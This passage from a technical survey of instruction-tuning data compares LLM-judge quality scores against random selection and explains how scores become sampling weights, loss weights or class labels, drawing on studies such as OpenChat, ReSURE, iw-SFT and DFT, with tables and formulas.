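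More than 80% of the prompts in both Tulu and SmolTalk were rated good or excellent. The prompts in Tulu's few multi-turn conversations were much weaker, with 26.5% rated poor or very poor. Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice made up about 10% of Tulu and 30% of SmolTalk. In single-turn examples, better prompts tended to have better replies. Excellent prompts mostly had reply scores between +1 and +5, and very poor ones between −11 and −7. Nearly 90% of multi-turn conversations in both mixtures scored 5, so the score did little to distinguish one from another. Difficulty was almost unrelated to reply quality.

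To check the judge, four of the researchers each reviewed 25 conversations. They agreed with the automatic tags on prompt quality 91% of the time and on reply quality 93% of the time. But they drew the sample from the filtered mixture, where nearly everything had already scored well, so the check can't show how often the scores rejected good conversations. Only one person reviewed each conversation, so it also doesn't measure how often people agree with each other.

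The first version of the selection rules drew on samples of about 100,000 examples each from Tulu and SmolTalk. It kept only excellent prompts, with a score of 5 for multi-turn conversations and an above-median reward for single-turn ones. Llama-3.1-8B trained on the resulting 80,000 examples averaged 48.3 over 14 benchmarks, compared with 48.1 for the Tulu sample and 48.9 for the SmolTalk sample. It scored 48.8 on HumanEval, lower than with either sample. The filtering had cut information-seeking requests to 12% of the data, from 25% in Tulu and 20% in SmolTalk. Putting back 3,000 slightly lower-scoring examples from depleted categories raised the average to 48.6 and the HumanEval score to 51.2, a gain of four problems out of 164.

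Applied to the full mixtures, the revised rules produced TuluTalk, with 808,000 examples.

| Training set | Examples | Average of 14 benchmarks | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 939,000 | 50.3 | 58.5 | 74.1 |
| SmolTalk | 1,044,000 | 51.4 | 54.5 | 74.5 |
| Both, unfiltered | 1,979,000 | 50.7 | 55.9 | 74.9 |
| TuluTalk | 808,000 | 51.6 | 56.5 | 74.8 |

TuluTalk's lead over SmolTalk is only 0.2 points, but it also came first on four other small models and on Llama after DPO. Training Llama on it took 38 GPU-hours, against 45 for Tulu and 49 for SmolTalk. There is no comparison with a model trained on 808,000 examples drawn at random from the combined pool, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from the scores and how much from blending two complementary mixtures at a smaller size.

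### What a minority of poor replies does

Filtering helps more when the bad examples would have done more damage. In the test described earlier, Kaur and colleagues replaced a fifth of 2,000 replies with either one-paragraph answers or long, deliberately sloppy ones.

| Replaced fifth | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | MT-Bench | WildBench | Reply length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 7.20 | −31.9 | 2,936 |
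| One paragraph | 31.6 | 7.32 | −32.3 | 2,336 |
| Sloppy | 24.6 | 6.90 | −47.5 | 2,435 |

Sloppy replies lowered the scores on all three tests, but short replies lowered only the AlpacaEval score. A scoring method that penalized short replies would therefore mostly reproduce that benchmark's bias toward longer replies.

In the earlier version of the data, sloppy replies sharply lowered the AlpacaEval score but barely changed the WildBench score. The WildBench score may be a copying error, because it is −47.50 for both versions. MT-Bench fell from 7.04 to 5.01, which supports the AlpacaEval result. In both versions, a fifth of the data lowered the AlpacaEval score by more than its share would suggest.

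### Scoring against a random sample

Random sampling requires no scoring, so a quality score is only worth computing if the examples it selects train a better model than a random sample does. Xia and colleagues tested six methods that don't need a stronger model as a judge. Each method selected 10,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, which has a million examples from 16 sources. The table gives average results on tests of reasoning, mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following.

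| Selection method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random (range of five draws) | 51.6–54.0 | 57.0–59.3 |
| LESS | 50.8 | 55.5 |
| IFD | 48.7 | 55.1 |
| SelectIT | 51.8 | 58.0 |
| Highest total loss | 47.6 | 54.0 |
| DiverseEvol (furthest from examples already chosen) | 53.5 | 59.6 |
| ZIP (least repetitive text) | 52.9 | 58.8 |
| Longest examples in each cluster | 56.2 | 58.2 |
| Whole pool, no selection | 57.2 | 59.7 |

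LESS, IFD and total loss did worse than the worst random draw on both models. No method was significantly better than random on this pool or on a second one of 440,000 WildChat conversations, though a test on so few scores could easily miss a small gain. Random selection was a good way to choose 10,000 examples, but the last row shows that training on the whole pool was better, which limits the claim in the paper's subtitle, "Random Selection is Almost All You Need". Xia and colleagues left LLM judges out of the experiment because of their cost.

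Length was the only criterion that clearly helped Llama. The researchers sorted the pool into clusters of similar examples and took long ones from each. The improvement may partly reflect the amount of training, since 10,000 long examples contain more tokens than 10,000 average ones. On Qwen, the same method did no better than random selection.

The clustering points to why random samples do well, which is that they preserve the variety of the pool. When Xia and colleagues picked the examples with the highest total loss within each cluster, instead of overall, Llama's average rose from 47.6 to 52.5. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, measured this variety directly. They clustered the data, then compared each cluster's share of the full set, $P$, with its share of the selected set, $Q$, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

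$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If three clusters hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the full data but 90%, 10% and 0% of a selected set, the divergence is 0.12 (using natural logarithms). A random set with shares of 48%, 32% and 20% has a divergence below 0.001.

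Pandia and colleagues tested five difficulty scores on three multiple-choice datasets. Random sets always had the lowest divergence and were often the best to train on. Divergence had a strong negative correlation with accuracy, from −0.71 to −0.90. Subset size may explain part of this correlation, because small sets both cover less and train worse. Picking one example per cluster did about as well as random selection on these datasets, but it did better than every other method on small subsets of Tulu 3, where a random sample can miss whole kinds of task.

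Scoring also brought little benefit in a test on reasoning data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares training on the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning against training on the same number chosen at random. The model scored 69.5 with the selected examples and 69.0 with the random ones, although the researchers had predicted that selection would win by more than 2 points. Training on all 62,562 examples also gave 69.5.

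In other studies, training on high-scoring data has beaten training on a random sample. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) scores recordings of coding agents at work by the structure of their steps. Training on a random set raised the share of tasks solved from 24.4% to 24.8%, while training on the top-scoring set raised it to 27.6%. Length explained little of the difference, since a top-scoring set with the same lengths as the random one still reached 27.0%. The advantage over random was 1.6 points on easy tasks and 4.5 on hard ones. In *The Harder The Better* (2025), a set drawn from AlpaGasus, the portion of Alpaca that ChatGPT had graded highly, beat a random sample of about 5% of the data. Alpaca is known to be noisy, so a judge had many real defects to find.

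*Less is More* (2026) reports a similar gain from training on scientific summaries chosen for their factual consistency with the source. One test used the same consistency measure that had selected the data, which favours models trained on the selected sets, but those models also did better on a separate measure, FineSurE. The model trained on the full pool of 100,000 still scored highest on a third measure, G-Eval.

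Matching examples to known target tasks can also work at large scale. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) tests RDS+, which ranks examples by how similar their internal representations in the model are to those of sample tasks. RDS+ beat a balanced random sample at every size, and training on 326,000 selected examples, about 6% of the pool, nearly matched training on the whole pool (50.8 against 50.9). But random selection beat all but two of the methods tested, and RDS+ needs so much computation that it was worth using only for selecting around 326,000 examples or more.

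Scoring is therefore most likely to beat a random sample of the same size when selection keeps the pool's variety and either the pool contains many defects that the score can detect or the developer knows which tasks matter. Scoring has little to find in a mixture that is already clean and broad. A developer who is unsure can combine top-scoring examples with random ones. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) found that sets split evenly between the two did better than sets of only top-scoring examples in three of five instruction-tuning experiments.

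### Choosing the reply that fits the model

The studies above mostly select prompts together with their replies. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) instead keeps the prompts and chooses among several replies to each. Its method, GRAPE, picks the reply to which the model already gives the highest probability before training. Although this is the reverse of selecting for difficulty, the two are compatible, because a hard prompt can still have one answer that is closer than the others to how the model writes. A reply's raw probability shrinks with every added token, so a developer copying the method should check for a bias towards short replies.

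In the main experiment, several models answered coding, mathematics and logic problems, and the researchers removed invalid solutions before selection. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.5 when trained on the solutions GRAPE selected, 38.8 on solutions from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest teacher, and 36.8 on the original dataset. It averaged 31.7 when trained on three times as many valid solutions chosen at random. These results support the compatibility explanation for why strong models can be poor teachers. However, the experiment had no random set of equal size, so it can't separate the benefit of fit from the harm of mixing many styles.

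Zhang and colleagues also applied GRAPE to 350,000 prompts from the data for Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the replies it selected beat Tulu 3's SFT model by 3.5%, with a third of the data and half as many epochs. The pool included replies that had won preference comparisons, which the Tulu SFT mixture lacks, so better replies may account for some of that gain. Fit is most useful for choosing among replies that have already passed a check for correctness, because a model can assign high probability to its own mistakes.

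### Why authorship is a poor substitute

Ranking conversations by who wrote them, with people above models or large models above small ones, can't replace scoring them, because quality varies too much within a single source. In Tulu 3, the judge rated 96% of mathematics prompts excellent but only 24% of brainstorming prompts, and it rated 27% of the brainstorming prompts very poor. The type of task can therefore matter more than the source. Using a well-known model doesn't guarantee useful replies either. In the GRAPE experiment, Mistral-7B averaged 32.7 whether it trained on Llama-3.1-405B's solutions or on the original dataset's.

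A dataset's reputation can also be misleading. Xia and colleagues expected the curated OpenHermes pool to beat WildChat's rambling real conversations, but most selection methods did better on WildChat. Recording who or what wrote a conversation is still useful because it shows where a stylistic habit or an error may have come from, and such habits can survive quality filtering.

### When the third reply is wrong

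Suppose a user asks an assistant to scale a recipe for six people, then to convert it to grams, then to convert the oven temperature of 350°F to Celsius. The assistant answers the first two requests correctly but gives 220°C for the third instead of about 177°C. The user then asks how long to bake the dish, and the assistant gives a time for 220°C.

A score based on the first exchange would miss the error. A single grade for the whole conversation might also miss it, given that nearly 90% of the multi-turn conversations in Tulu and SmolTalk got full marks. Grading each reply separately, with the judge shown everything that came before it, solves this problem. If the grades here were 5, 5, 1 and 2, the minimum of 1 would show that something is badly wrong, whereas the average of 3.25 would make the conversation look mediocre but usable.

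The developer can cut the conversation after the second reply, or rewrite the third reply, which means rewriting the fourth as well. If the user had instead questioned the temperature and the assistant had corrected it, the grades might be 5, 5, 1 and 5, and the last reply would be a valuable example of fixing a mistake. The developer could then keep the whole conversation and set the loss mask to 0 on the third reply, much as NVIDIA did with mediocre earlier replies. Methods such as ReSURE instead adjust the weight of each turn during training.

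### Checking a score before using it

A developer can test a scoring method by having people grade a small sample of conversations. Two hundred are enough to find gross failures if the sample draws equally from each main type of task and each range of scores, including the ranges the method would reject. Two people should grade each conversation without seeing its score, source or author, and look up any facts they are unsure of. A third person can settle large disagreements. If the graders rate the rejected conversations as highly as the accepted ones, the score isn't measuring quality.

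Raw agreement between a judge and a person can be misleading when most grades are high. If each gives top marks to 90% of conversations at random, they will agree on whether a conversation deserves top marks 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

An observed agreement of 93% then gives a kappa of 0.61, which is respectable but much less impressive. The judge's agreement with the human graders should be compared with the two graders' agreement with each other. A second judge from a different model family should grade the same sample, and the developer should check whether either judge's scores rise with length or favour its own family's replies.

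The last check is to train on the selected set and on several random sets from the same pool, using the same settings. The random sets should match the selected set in both number of examples and number of tokens. One random set isn't enough, because the five random draws from OpenHermes differed by up to 2.4 points in average score, which is more than many published gains. Random sets that also match the selected set's share of each task type show whether the score does more than change the mix of tasks. The developer should decide in advance how large a gain would justify the cost of scoring, and should include tests that aren't graded by an LLM. If the selected set doesn't beat the random sets by that margin, the sensible choice is to remove duplicates and obvious defects, then sample at random from what remains.

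## Turning quality scores into training weights

A developer who has scored a pool of conversations can use the scores in four ways. The developer can drop conversations that score below a cut-off, show the better ones more often (a sampling weight), multiply the loss on each one by a number that depends on its score (a loss weight), or write its quality class into the prompt during training and request the best class when the model is in use. Dropping weak conversations loses whatever the model could have learned from them. The other methods keep every conversation, but their effect on training is often far from what a developer would expect from the weights.

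### The weighted loss

To weight the loss, the developer gives conversation $i$ a weight $w_i$ of zero or more and adds it to the earlier formula:

$$\mathcal{L}_w(\theta) = -\,\frac{\sum_i w_i \sum_t m_{i,t}\,\log p_\theta(x_{i,t} \mid x_{i,<t})}{\sum_i w_i \sum_t m_{i,t}}$$

If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary SFT loss. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) treats filtering as the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. Only the ratios between weights matter, because a factor common to all of them cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction.

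Suppose a batch contains the "Canberra" reply, whose three tokens have a total loss of 1.72, and a poor three-token reply with a total loss of 6.00. With equal weights, the average loss per token is 7.72 / 6, or 1.29. If the poor reply has a weight of 0.5, the weighted average is 4.72 / 4.5, or 1.05, and the poor reply's share of the weighted tokens falls from a half to a third.

A low weight reduces how much the model learns from a reply, but Li and colleagues show that the direct effect of a positive weight on a token is always to make that token more likely. A sloppy reply with a weight of 0.1 therefore still teaches the model a little sloppiness, and a weight of 0 doesn't undo a bad habit the model already has.

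### Sampling weights and loss weights

Sampling weights and loss weights push the model in the same direction on average. Let $g_i$ be the direction in which conversation $i$ would move the parameters, $N$ the number of conversations and $\bar w$ their mean weight. If software draws conversations with probabilities proportional to their weights, the average push is

$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\, g_i \;=\; \frac{1}{\bar w}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i\, g_i$$

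Apart from the constant $1/\bar w$, the right-hand side is the average push when software draws every conversation equally often and multiplies conversation $i$'s loss by $w_i$. The constant acts like a change in the learning rate, and optimisers such as Adam largely cancel it.

This equality holds for a single training step. Over a whole run, a conversation with a sampling weight of 3 appears three times as often as one with a weight of 1, and by its second appearance the model has already learned from it. Many repetitions make the model more likely to memorise the wording. With a loss weight of 3, the conversation appears once per pass through the data, and its gradient is multiplied by three.

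The methods also differ in gradient noise, the random variation in the gradient from one batch to the next. Sampling weights give a steadier signal from a small source than loss weights do. Suppose 5% of a pool is human-authored and the developer wants it to have 20% of the influence. With loss weights, a batch of 128 conversations contains about 6 human-authored ones, give or take 2.5, so their influence typically varies by almost 40% between batches. With sampling weights, the batch contains about 26, give or take 4.5, so their influence typically varies by 18%.

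Sampling also saves computation, since a conversation with a loss weight of 0.1 takes as long to process as one with a weight of 1. Loss weights are easier to change during training, which is why most methods that automatically adjust weights use them.

### How far a weight moves the mixture

A pool of 100,000 conversations might contain 5,000 written by people, 60,000 hybrids in which a person corrected a model's draft, and 35,000 written by a model alone. A developer who trusts the human-written conversations most might give the three groups weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, respectively. The weighted counts would then be 4,500, 42,000 and 17,500, for a total of 64,000.

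| Share of the training signal | Human | Hybrid | Fully synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| By conversation, unweighted | 5.0% | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| By conversation, weights 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 7.0% | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| By conversation, weights 3, 0.7, 0.5 | 20.1% | 56.4% | 23.5% |
| By token, unweighted | 1.3% | 62.3% | 36.4% |
| By token, weights 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 1.9% | 69.3% | 28.9% |
| By token, weights 3, 0.7, 0.5 | 5.9% | 66.4% | 27.7% |

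The weights look like a strong preference for human data, but they raise its share only from 5% to 7%. The hybrid share also rises, because 0.7 is above the average weight of 0.64. To give a source of $n$ conversations a share $s$, the developer needs a weight of

$$w = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{W}{n}$$

where $W$ is the sum of the weights of all the other conversations. For a 20% human share, this is 0.25 × 59,500 / 5,000, or 2.98. A weight that merely restates a score out of 1 can't get there.

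The lower half of the table assumes that human replies average 150 tokens and other replies average 600. The weighted loss above counts by token, like the ordinary SFT loss, so human replies supply 1.3% of the training signal before weighting. A weight of 3 raises that to only 5.9%, and reaching 20% would take a weight of about 12.

The alternative is to average the loss within each conversation before applying the weights:

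$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conv}}(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\bar\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $\bar\ell_i$ is the average loss per counted token in conversation $i$. This rule gives the shares in the upper half of the table. It also makes each token in a 150-token reply count four times as much as one in a 600-token reply, so errors in short replies do more damage. Neither rule is always right, but a developer who sets weights without checking which one the software uses may give human-written conversations a third or less of their intended share.

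Software often splits a batch into smaller pieces to fit in memory, which can cause a worse problem. If each piece holds one conversation and the software divides the weighted loss by the sum of the weights in that piece, the weight cancels out. The developer then trains on unweighted data without any error message. Printing each source's share of the weighted loss for a few hundred batches reveals both problems before the developer wastes a training run.

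### Labelling the quality class

In *OpenChat*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tried labels, loss weights and filtering on the same data. They used about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared, of which about 6,000 had replies from GPT-4 and the rest from the weaker GPT-3.5. They used the name of the model that wrote the replies as a crude quality score.

Wang and colleagues derived their method from an RL objective that rewards good replies and penalises the model for moving too far from the training data. The best solution multiplies the probability of each reply by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward for its class and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This factor becomes the loss weight. It is the same for every reply in a class, so they simply set it to 1 for GPT-4 conversations and 0.1 for GPT-3.5 ones. Counted by conversation, the GPT-4 data then had 48%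 of the total weight, although it made up less than a tenth of the pool.

They also named the class in the role markers, which were "GPT4 User" and "GPT4 Assistant" in one class and "GPT3 User" and "GPT3 Assistant" in the other. At inference, the prompt always used the GPT-4 markers. The table gives win rates for Llama-2-13B against older OpenAI models, as judged by GPT-4 models.

| Use of the quality class | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Vicuna-bench | Average |
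|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 33.1 | 46.3 | 52.7 |
| Loss weights only | 79.1 | 38.1 | 64.4 | 60.5 |
| Keep only GPT-4 conversations | 85.8 | 33.4 | 84.4 | 64.5 |
| Labels only | 89.1 | 52.8 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Labels and loss weights | 89.5 | 57.5 | 85.0 | 77.3 |

Labels were much more effective than weights. Adding labels to plain SFT raised the average score by 21 points, while adding loss weights raised it by only 8, less than discarding nine tenths of the data did. With labels, the model could learn from the subject matter of the GPT-3.5 conversations without adopting their style as its default. Switching the prompt to the GPT-3.5 markers lowered the scores substantially, so the model had learned to tell the classes apart.

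GPT-4 was the judge, though, and its preference for its own prose would favour every method in the table that emphasises GPT-4 replies. On AGIEval, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that needs no judge, the full OpenChat model was the only 13-billion-parameter fine-tuned model tested that beat the base model. That is some evidence against forgetting, but the other models were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

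Labels also work only if the classes differ mainly in quality. If the best class consists mostly of coding conversations, prompting the model for that class may bring coding habits into replies about other subjects.

### Fixed weights in a large mixture

OpenChat was one of the models for the weighting used in *Bielik 7B v0.1*, a Polish assistant based on Mistral-7B that Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2024) describe. There was no large open set of Polish conversations, so the team combined whatever it could write, generate or borrow into 2.3 million instructions with more than 700 million tokens. Three fixed rules set the loss weights:

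| Weight | Data |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Polish instructions and dialogues written by annotators, and two public English sets, OpenHermes-2.5 and Orca-Math |
| 0.7 | Instructions that a model generated from Polish articles and people then checked and corrected |
| 0.5 | Instructions generated in the same way but not checked |

The two English sets are largely synthetic and made up half of the instructions, yet they had the same weight as the annotators' own work. Human checking raised the weight of the generated Polish data only from 0.5 to 0.7, which is a modest difference because such weights had little effect on the shares in the worked example.

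Ociepa and colleagues also multiplied the learning rate by $\sqrt{T/B}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the batch and $B$ is a baseline token count. A batch with a quarter of the baseline tokens therefore gets half the learning rate, which prevents a batch of very short replies from moving the model as far as a full one. The factor is the same for every reply in a batch, so it can't rebalance short replies against long ones there.

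Bielik scored 5.40 out of 10 on a Polish version of MT-Bench. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 scored 5.75, and the previous Mistral version scored 2.05, mostly because it seldom answered in Polish. Bielik's developers didn't train a version with equal weights, so these scores don't show whether the weighting helped. Bielik shows that weighted SFT is feasible on millions of examples, but OpenChat remains the better evidence of what the weights do.

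### Weights that respond to the loss

Fixed weights depend on someone having judged each source or conversation in advance. ReSURE, a method that Du, Xiang and colleagues (2025) developed for multi-turn data, instead lowers a conversation's weight during training if its loss is unusually high. Later turns depend on more context and are harder to predict, so a single limit would penalise long conversations. The software therefore groups examples by the depth of their last counted turn and keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the loss for each group. The threshold is $\tau = \mu + \sigma$, and an example whose loss $\ell$ is above it gets the weight

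$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\ell - \tau}{\tau}\right)$$

If conversations with four turns have a mean loss of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the threshold is 1.5. An example with a loss of 1.4 keeps its full weight, while losses of 2.1 and 3.0 reduce the weight to 0.67 and 0.37. A floor based on the lowest weights in the batch stops any example from losing all influence. High-loss examples don't enter the running averages, so a run of bad data can't raise the threshold.

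An implementation has to treat $w$ as a constant when computing the gradient. Above the threshold, the product $w\ell$ decreases as the loss increases, so differentiating through $w$ would train the model to increase the loss on those examples.

The weight applies to a whole training example. To reduce the influence of one bad reply, such as the one with the wrong oven temperature in the recipe conversation, a developer would have to split the conversation into one example per reply. The earlier turns in each example would then be context with a mask of 0.

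Du and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant, on 20,000 conversations from each of several sources. GPT-4 graded the model's responses from 1 to 10. Before this fine-tuning, the model scored 7.13 on MT-Bench and 6.64 on an extended multi-turn version.

| Training data | MT-Bench, ordinary SFT | MT-Bench, ReSURE | Extended, ordinary SFT | Extended, ReSURE |
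|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2Lingual | 7.21 | 7.16 | 6.65 | 6.71 |
| ChatAlpaca | 6.97 | 7.29 | 5.99 | 6.76 |
| UltraChat | 6.68 | 7.32 | 6.22 | 6.76 |
| ShareGPT | 6.08 | 7.83 | 5.80 | 6.83 |
| WildChat | 7.14 | 7.21 | 6.74 | 6.72 |
| OpenAssistant | 6.20 | 7.26 | 5.48 | 6.83 |

Ordinary SFT often made the model worse, while ReSURE slightly improved it. Human graders also preferred ReSURE on the extended test, rating it 3.66 overall, compared with 2.98 for ordinary SFT and 3.04 for the original model.

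The weights account for only a small part of this difference. When Du and colleagues turned off only the down-weighting, ChatAlpaca's MT-Bench score fell from 7.29 to 7.19, still well above the 6.97 for ordinary SFT. On the extended test, it fell from 6.76 to 6.70, compared with 5.99 for ordinary SFT. Other parts of the procedure, perhaps the warm-up on 640 high-quality dialogues, must account for most of the gain.

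Filtering was also more useful combined with ReSURE than as a substitute for it. After a reward model removed the lowest-scoring quarter of the data, ordinary SFT rose to 7.15 on MT-Bench and 6.68 on the extended test, while ReSURE rose to 7.58 and 7.35. ReSURE worked less well on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Like the difficulty scores, ReSURE can't distinguish a wrong reply from one that contains something new. It is therefore reasonable protection for a model that is already good at the task, but a poor choice for teaching an unfamiliar behaviour, because the examples that teach it will have the highest loss.

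### Filtered data as reinforcement learning

The RL argument behind OpenChat's weights also applies to ordinary filtering. RL aims to maximise the average reward of the replies a model writes itself, while SFT uses replies from another source. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect the two with importance weights. The importance weight of a reply $y$ is its probability under the current model, $p_\theta(y)$, divided by its probability under the source that wrote it, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. If the model is twice as likely as the source to write a reply, the reply counts double. With $R(y)$ as the reward, the expected reward is

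$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,R(y)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[R(y)\,\log p_\theta(y)\big] + \text{constant}$$

The second step uses the fact that $x$ is never less than $1 + \log x$. If the reward is 1 for replies that pass a filter and 0 for the rest, the right-hand side is the SFT objective on the filtered data, apart from constants. Training on filtered data therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. With other positive rewards, the SFT objective becomes a weighted loss. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes ordinary SFT as reward-weighted SFT in which every positive reward is 1.

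Quality classes can be turned into sampling weights by including each reply in the training set once for every threshold its score exceeds. With thresholds of 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, a reply that scores 5 is included three times, while a reply that scores 3 is included once because it exceeds only the threshold of 2. This rule gives the developer a reason for choosing particular weights, provided that each step on the scale represents the same difference in value.

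The lower limit is close to the true reward only while the model resembles the source. When the ratio $x$ is 1, $1 + \log x$ is also 1, but when $x$ is 5, $1 + \log x$ is only about 2.6. Qin and Springenberg therefore put an importance weight back into the loss, in a method called iw-SFT. As training proceeds, iw-SFT gives more weight to replies that the model has become more likely to produce than the source was.

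These weights can become extreme because the ratio for a reply is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the model is 5% more likely than the source to write each of 100 tokens, the reply has a ratio of about 131. A few such replies would dominate training, so developers have to limit the weights. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which uses iw-SFT as a baseline, applies the ratio to each token and keeps it between 0.2 and 1.8.

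A model trained with iw-SFT on curated reasoning data scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 64.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It outperformed standard SFT on the same data. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each one is worth more than 3 percentage points. In the comparison with Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning, iw-SFT behaved similarly during training but performed worse in the end.

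*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) introduces Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which applies weights to individual tokens. Li and colleagues explain that in ordinary SFT, the gradient on a token's raw score has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability, so the model learns most from the least likely tokens. Some of these carry new information, and others are errors or arbitrary choices of wording. DFT addresses this by multiplying each token's loss by $p$, which changes the size of the gradient to $p(1-p)$.

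| Probability of the token | Push in ordinary SFT | Push in DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

DFT beat ordinary SFT on several difficult benchmarks in mathematics, programming and tasks that combine text with images. Its drawback, also shown in the table, is that a fact or behaviour new to the model has almost no effect on training.

Weights that depend on the current model can also make its outputs less varied. A likely token gets a higher weight, which makes it still more likely at the next step. According to *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026), DFT increasingly concentrates the model on its most probable outputs. The paper's method takes the weights from a frozen copy of the original model, so training doesn't change them. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) instead keeps DFT's weights and adds a small penalty for moving away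 from the base model. This method did better than ordinary SFT and DFT in mathematics, medical knowledge and programming.

Li and colleagues leave the training loss unweighted and adjust the model after ordinary SFT. They freeze the change that SFT made to the model and learn multipliers that can shrink, reverse or amplify parts of it. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their method averaged 43.6 in mathematics, 6.1 points higher than DFT. The multipliers favour whatever makes the model more certain of its next token, so the method relies on certainty being correlated with correctness. That is more plausible for a strong mathematics model than for a model giving open-ended advice.

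### Learning weights from a target set

The weights so far come from a source label, a quality score or the model's own predictions. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learn them by measuring how they affect performance on a small, trusted target set. The procedure has these steps:

1. Give every training example a weight of 1.
2. Train a small model on the weighted data for one segment, typically a tenth of a full run.
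3. Measure the model's loss on the target set.
4. Compute the metagradient, which estimates for each example how the target loss would have changed if its weight had been slightly higher.
5. Raise the weights that would have lowered the target loss, reduce those that would have raised it, and set any negative weight to 0.
6. Continue with the next segment. At the end of the run, reset the model but keep the weights, and repeat for several runs.
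7. Train the final model, which can be larger, with the learned weights.

The metagradient is easiest to understand for a segment of a single training step. If $\eta$ is the size of the step, $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$ and $g_{\text{target}}$ is the gradient of the target loss, then

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\; g_i \cdot g_{\text{target}}$$

For the directions used earlier for LESS, (3, 4) and (4, 3), and a step size of 0.01, the dot product is 24 and the metagradient is −0.24, so the example's weight should rise. Over one step, the method therefore compares directions much as LESS does. Over a longer segment, it also accounts for how examples interact, such as when one makes another redundant. Driss and colleagues found that very short segments did significantly worse.

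They tested the method on reward models, not on SFT. Each training example was a prompt with two replies and a label for the better one. Most examples came from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. A reward model trained on about 155,000 of these comparisons with equal weights had a loss of 0.663 on separate science, mathematics and coding comparisons, barely better than the 0.693 a model would get by guessing. Learned weights lowered the loss to 0.557.

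The test of combining human and synthetic data used 45,000 comparisons labeled by people and 110,000 in which Gemini 3 Flash chose the better reply. Gemini's choices matched people's 68% of the time. With equal weights, training on the human labels alone gave the best model, and adding the synthetic labels did not improve it. With learned weights, the model trained on synthetic labels alone came much closer to the one trained on human labels, and training on both gave a better model than either source alone.

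This is encouraging for SFT, but the analogy is limited because the synthetic part of this experiment was a one-word judgement about existing replies. A synthetic conversation contains hundreds of tokens whose style and errors the model learns to reproduce, and a single weight applies to both the good and the bad parts.

A target set of a few thousand examples is also easy to overfit when there are 155,000 weights to adjust. In the run that used the full set of human comparisons and 3,000 expert-level target examples, the first few updates lowered the loss on separate test data, but later ones raised it while the target loss kept falling. Driss and colleagues used the loss on another 100 examples to decide when to stop each run. They also tried a rule that computes each weight from a numerical representation of the text. This rule has only 4,609 adjustable numbers, performed about as well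 as individual weights, and could score new data without further training.

The target set can be small if the developer trains directly on the remaining trusted data. Driss and colleagues compared training on all their trusted science comparisons, using all of them as the target, and keeping 250 as the target while training on the rest. Splitting the data this way gave the lowest test loss at every budget they tried. For SFT, this suggests using a few hundred excellent conversations to guide the weights and adding the other excellent ones to the training mixture.

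Learning the weights takes a lot of compute. On 77,000 comparisons, the method needed about 58 GPU-hours with a 0.5-billion-parameter model before it gave a better result for the compute used than the alternatives. Weights learned at that size also improved models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so a developer could learn them once and reuse them in several training runs.

### Repetition and lost variety

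Large weights concentrate training on a few examples. If the developer in the worked example uses token averaging and reaches a 20% human share by sampling, human conversations need a weight of 12. They then make up half of all draws, so each of the 5,000 appears ten times in 100,000 draws. Over three such passes, each would appear thirty times, while many synthetic conversations would never appear.

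Experiments by Driss and colleagues give some idea of the damage repetition can do. To compare with their own method, they scored examples in three other ways, kept only the best, and repeated those until the set was back to its original size. When they kept 90% of the data, the test losses were between 0.62 and 0.64. When they kept 10%, so that each example appeared about ten times, the losses were 1.02, 1.74 and 1.76, far worse than guessing.

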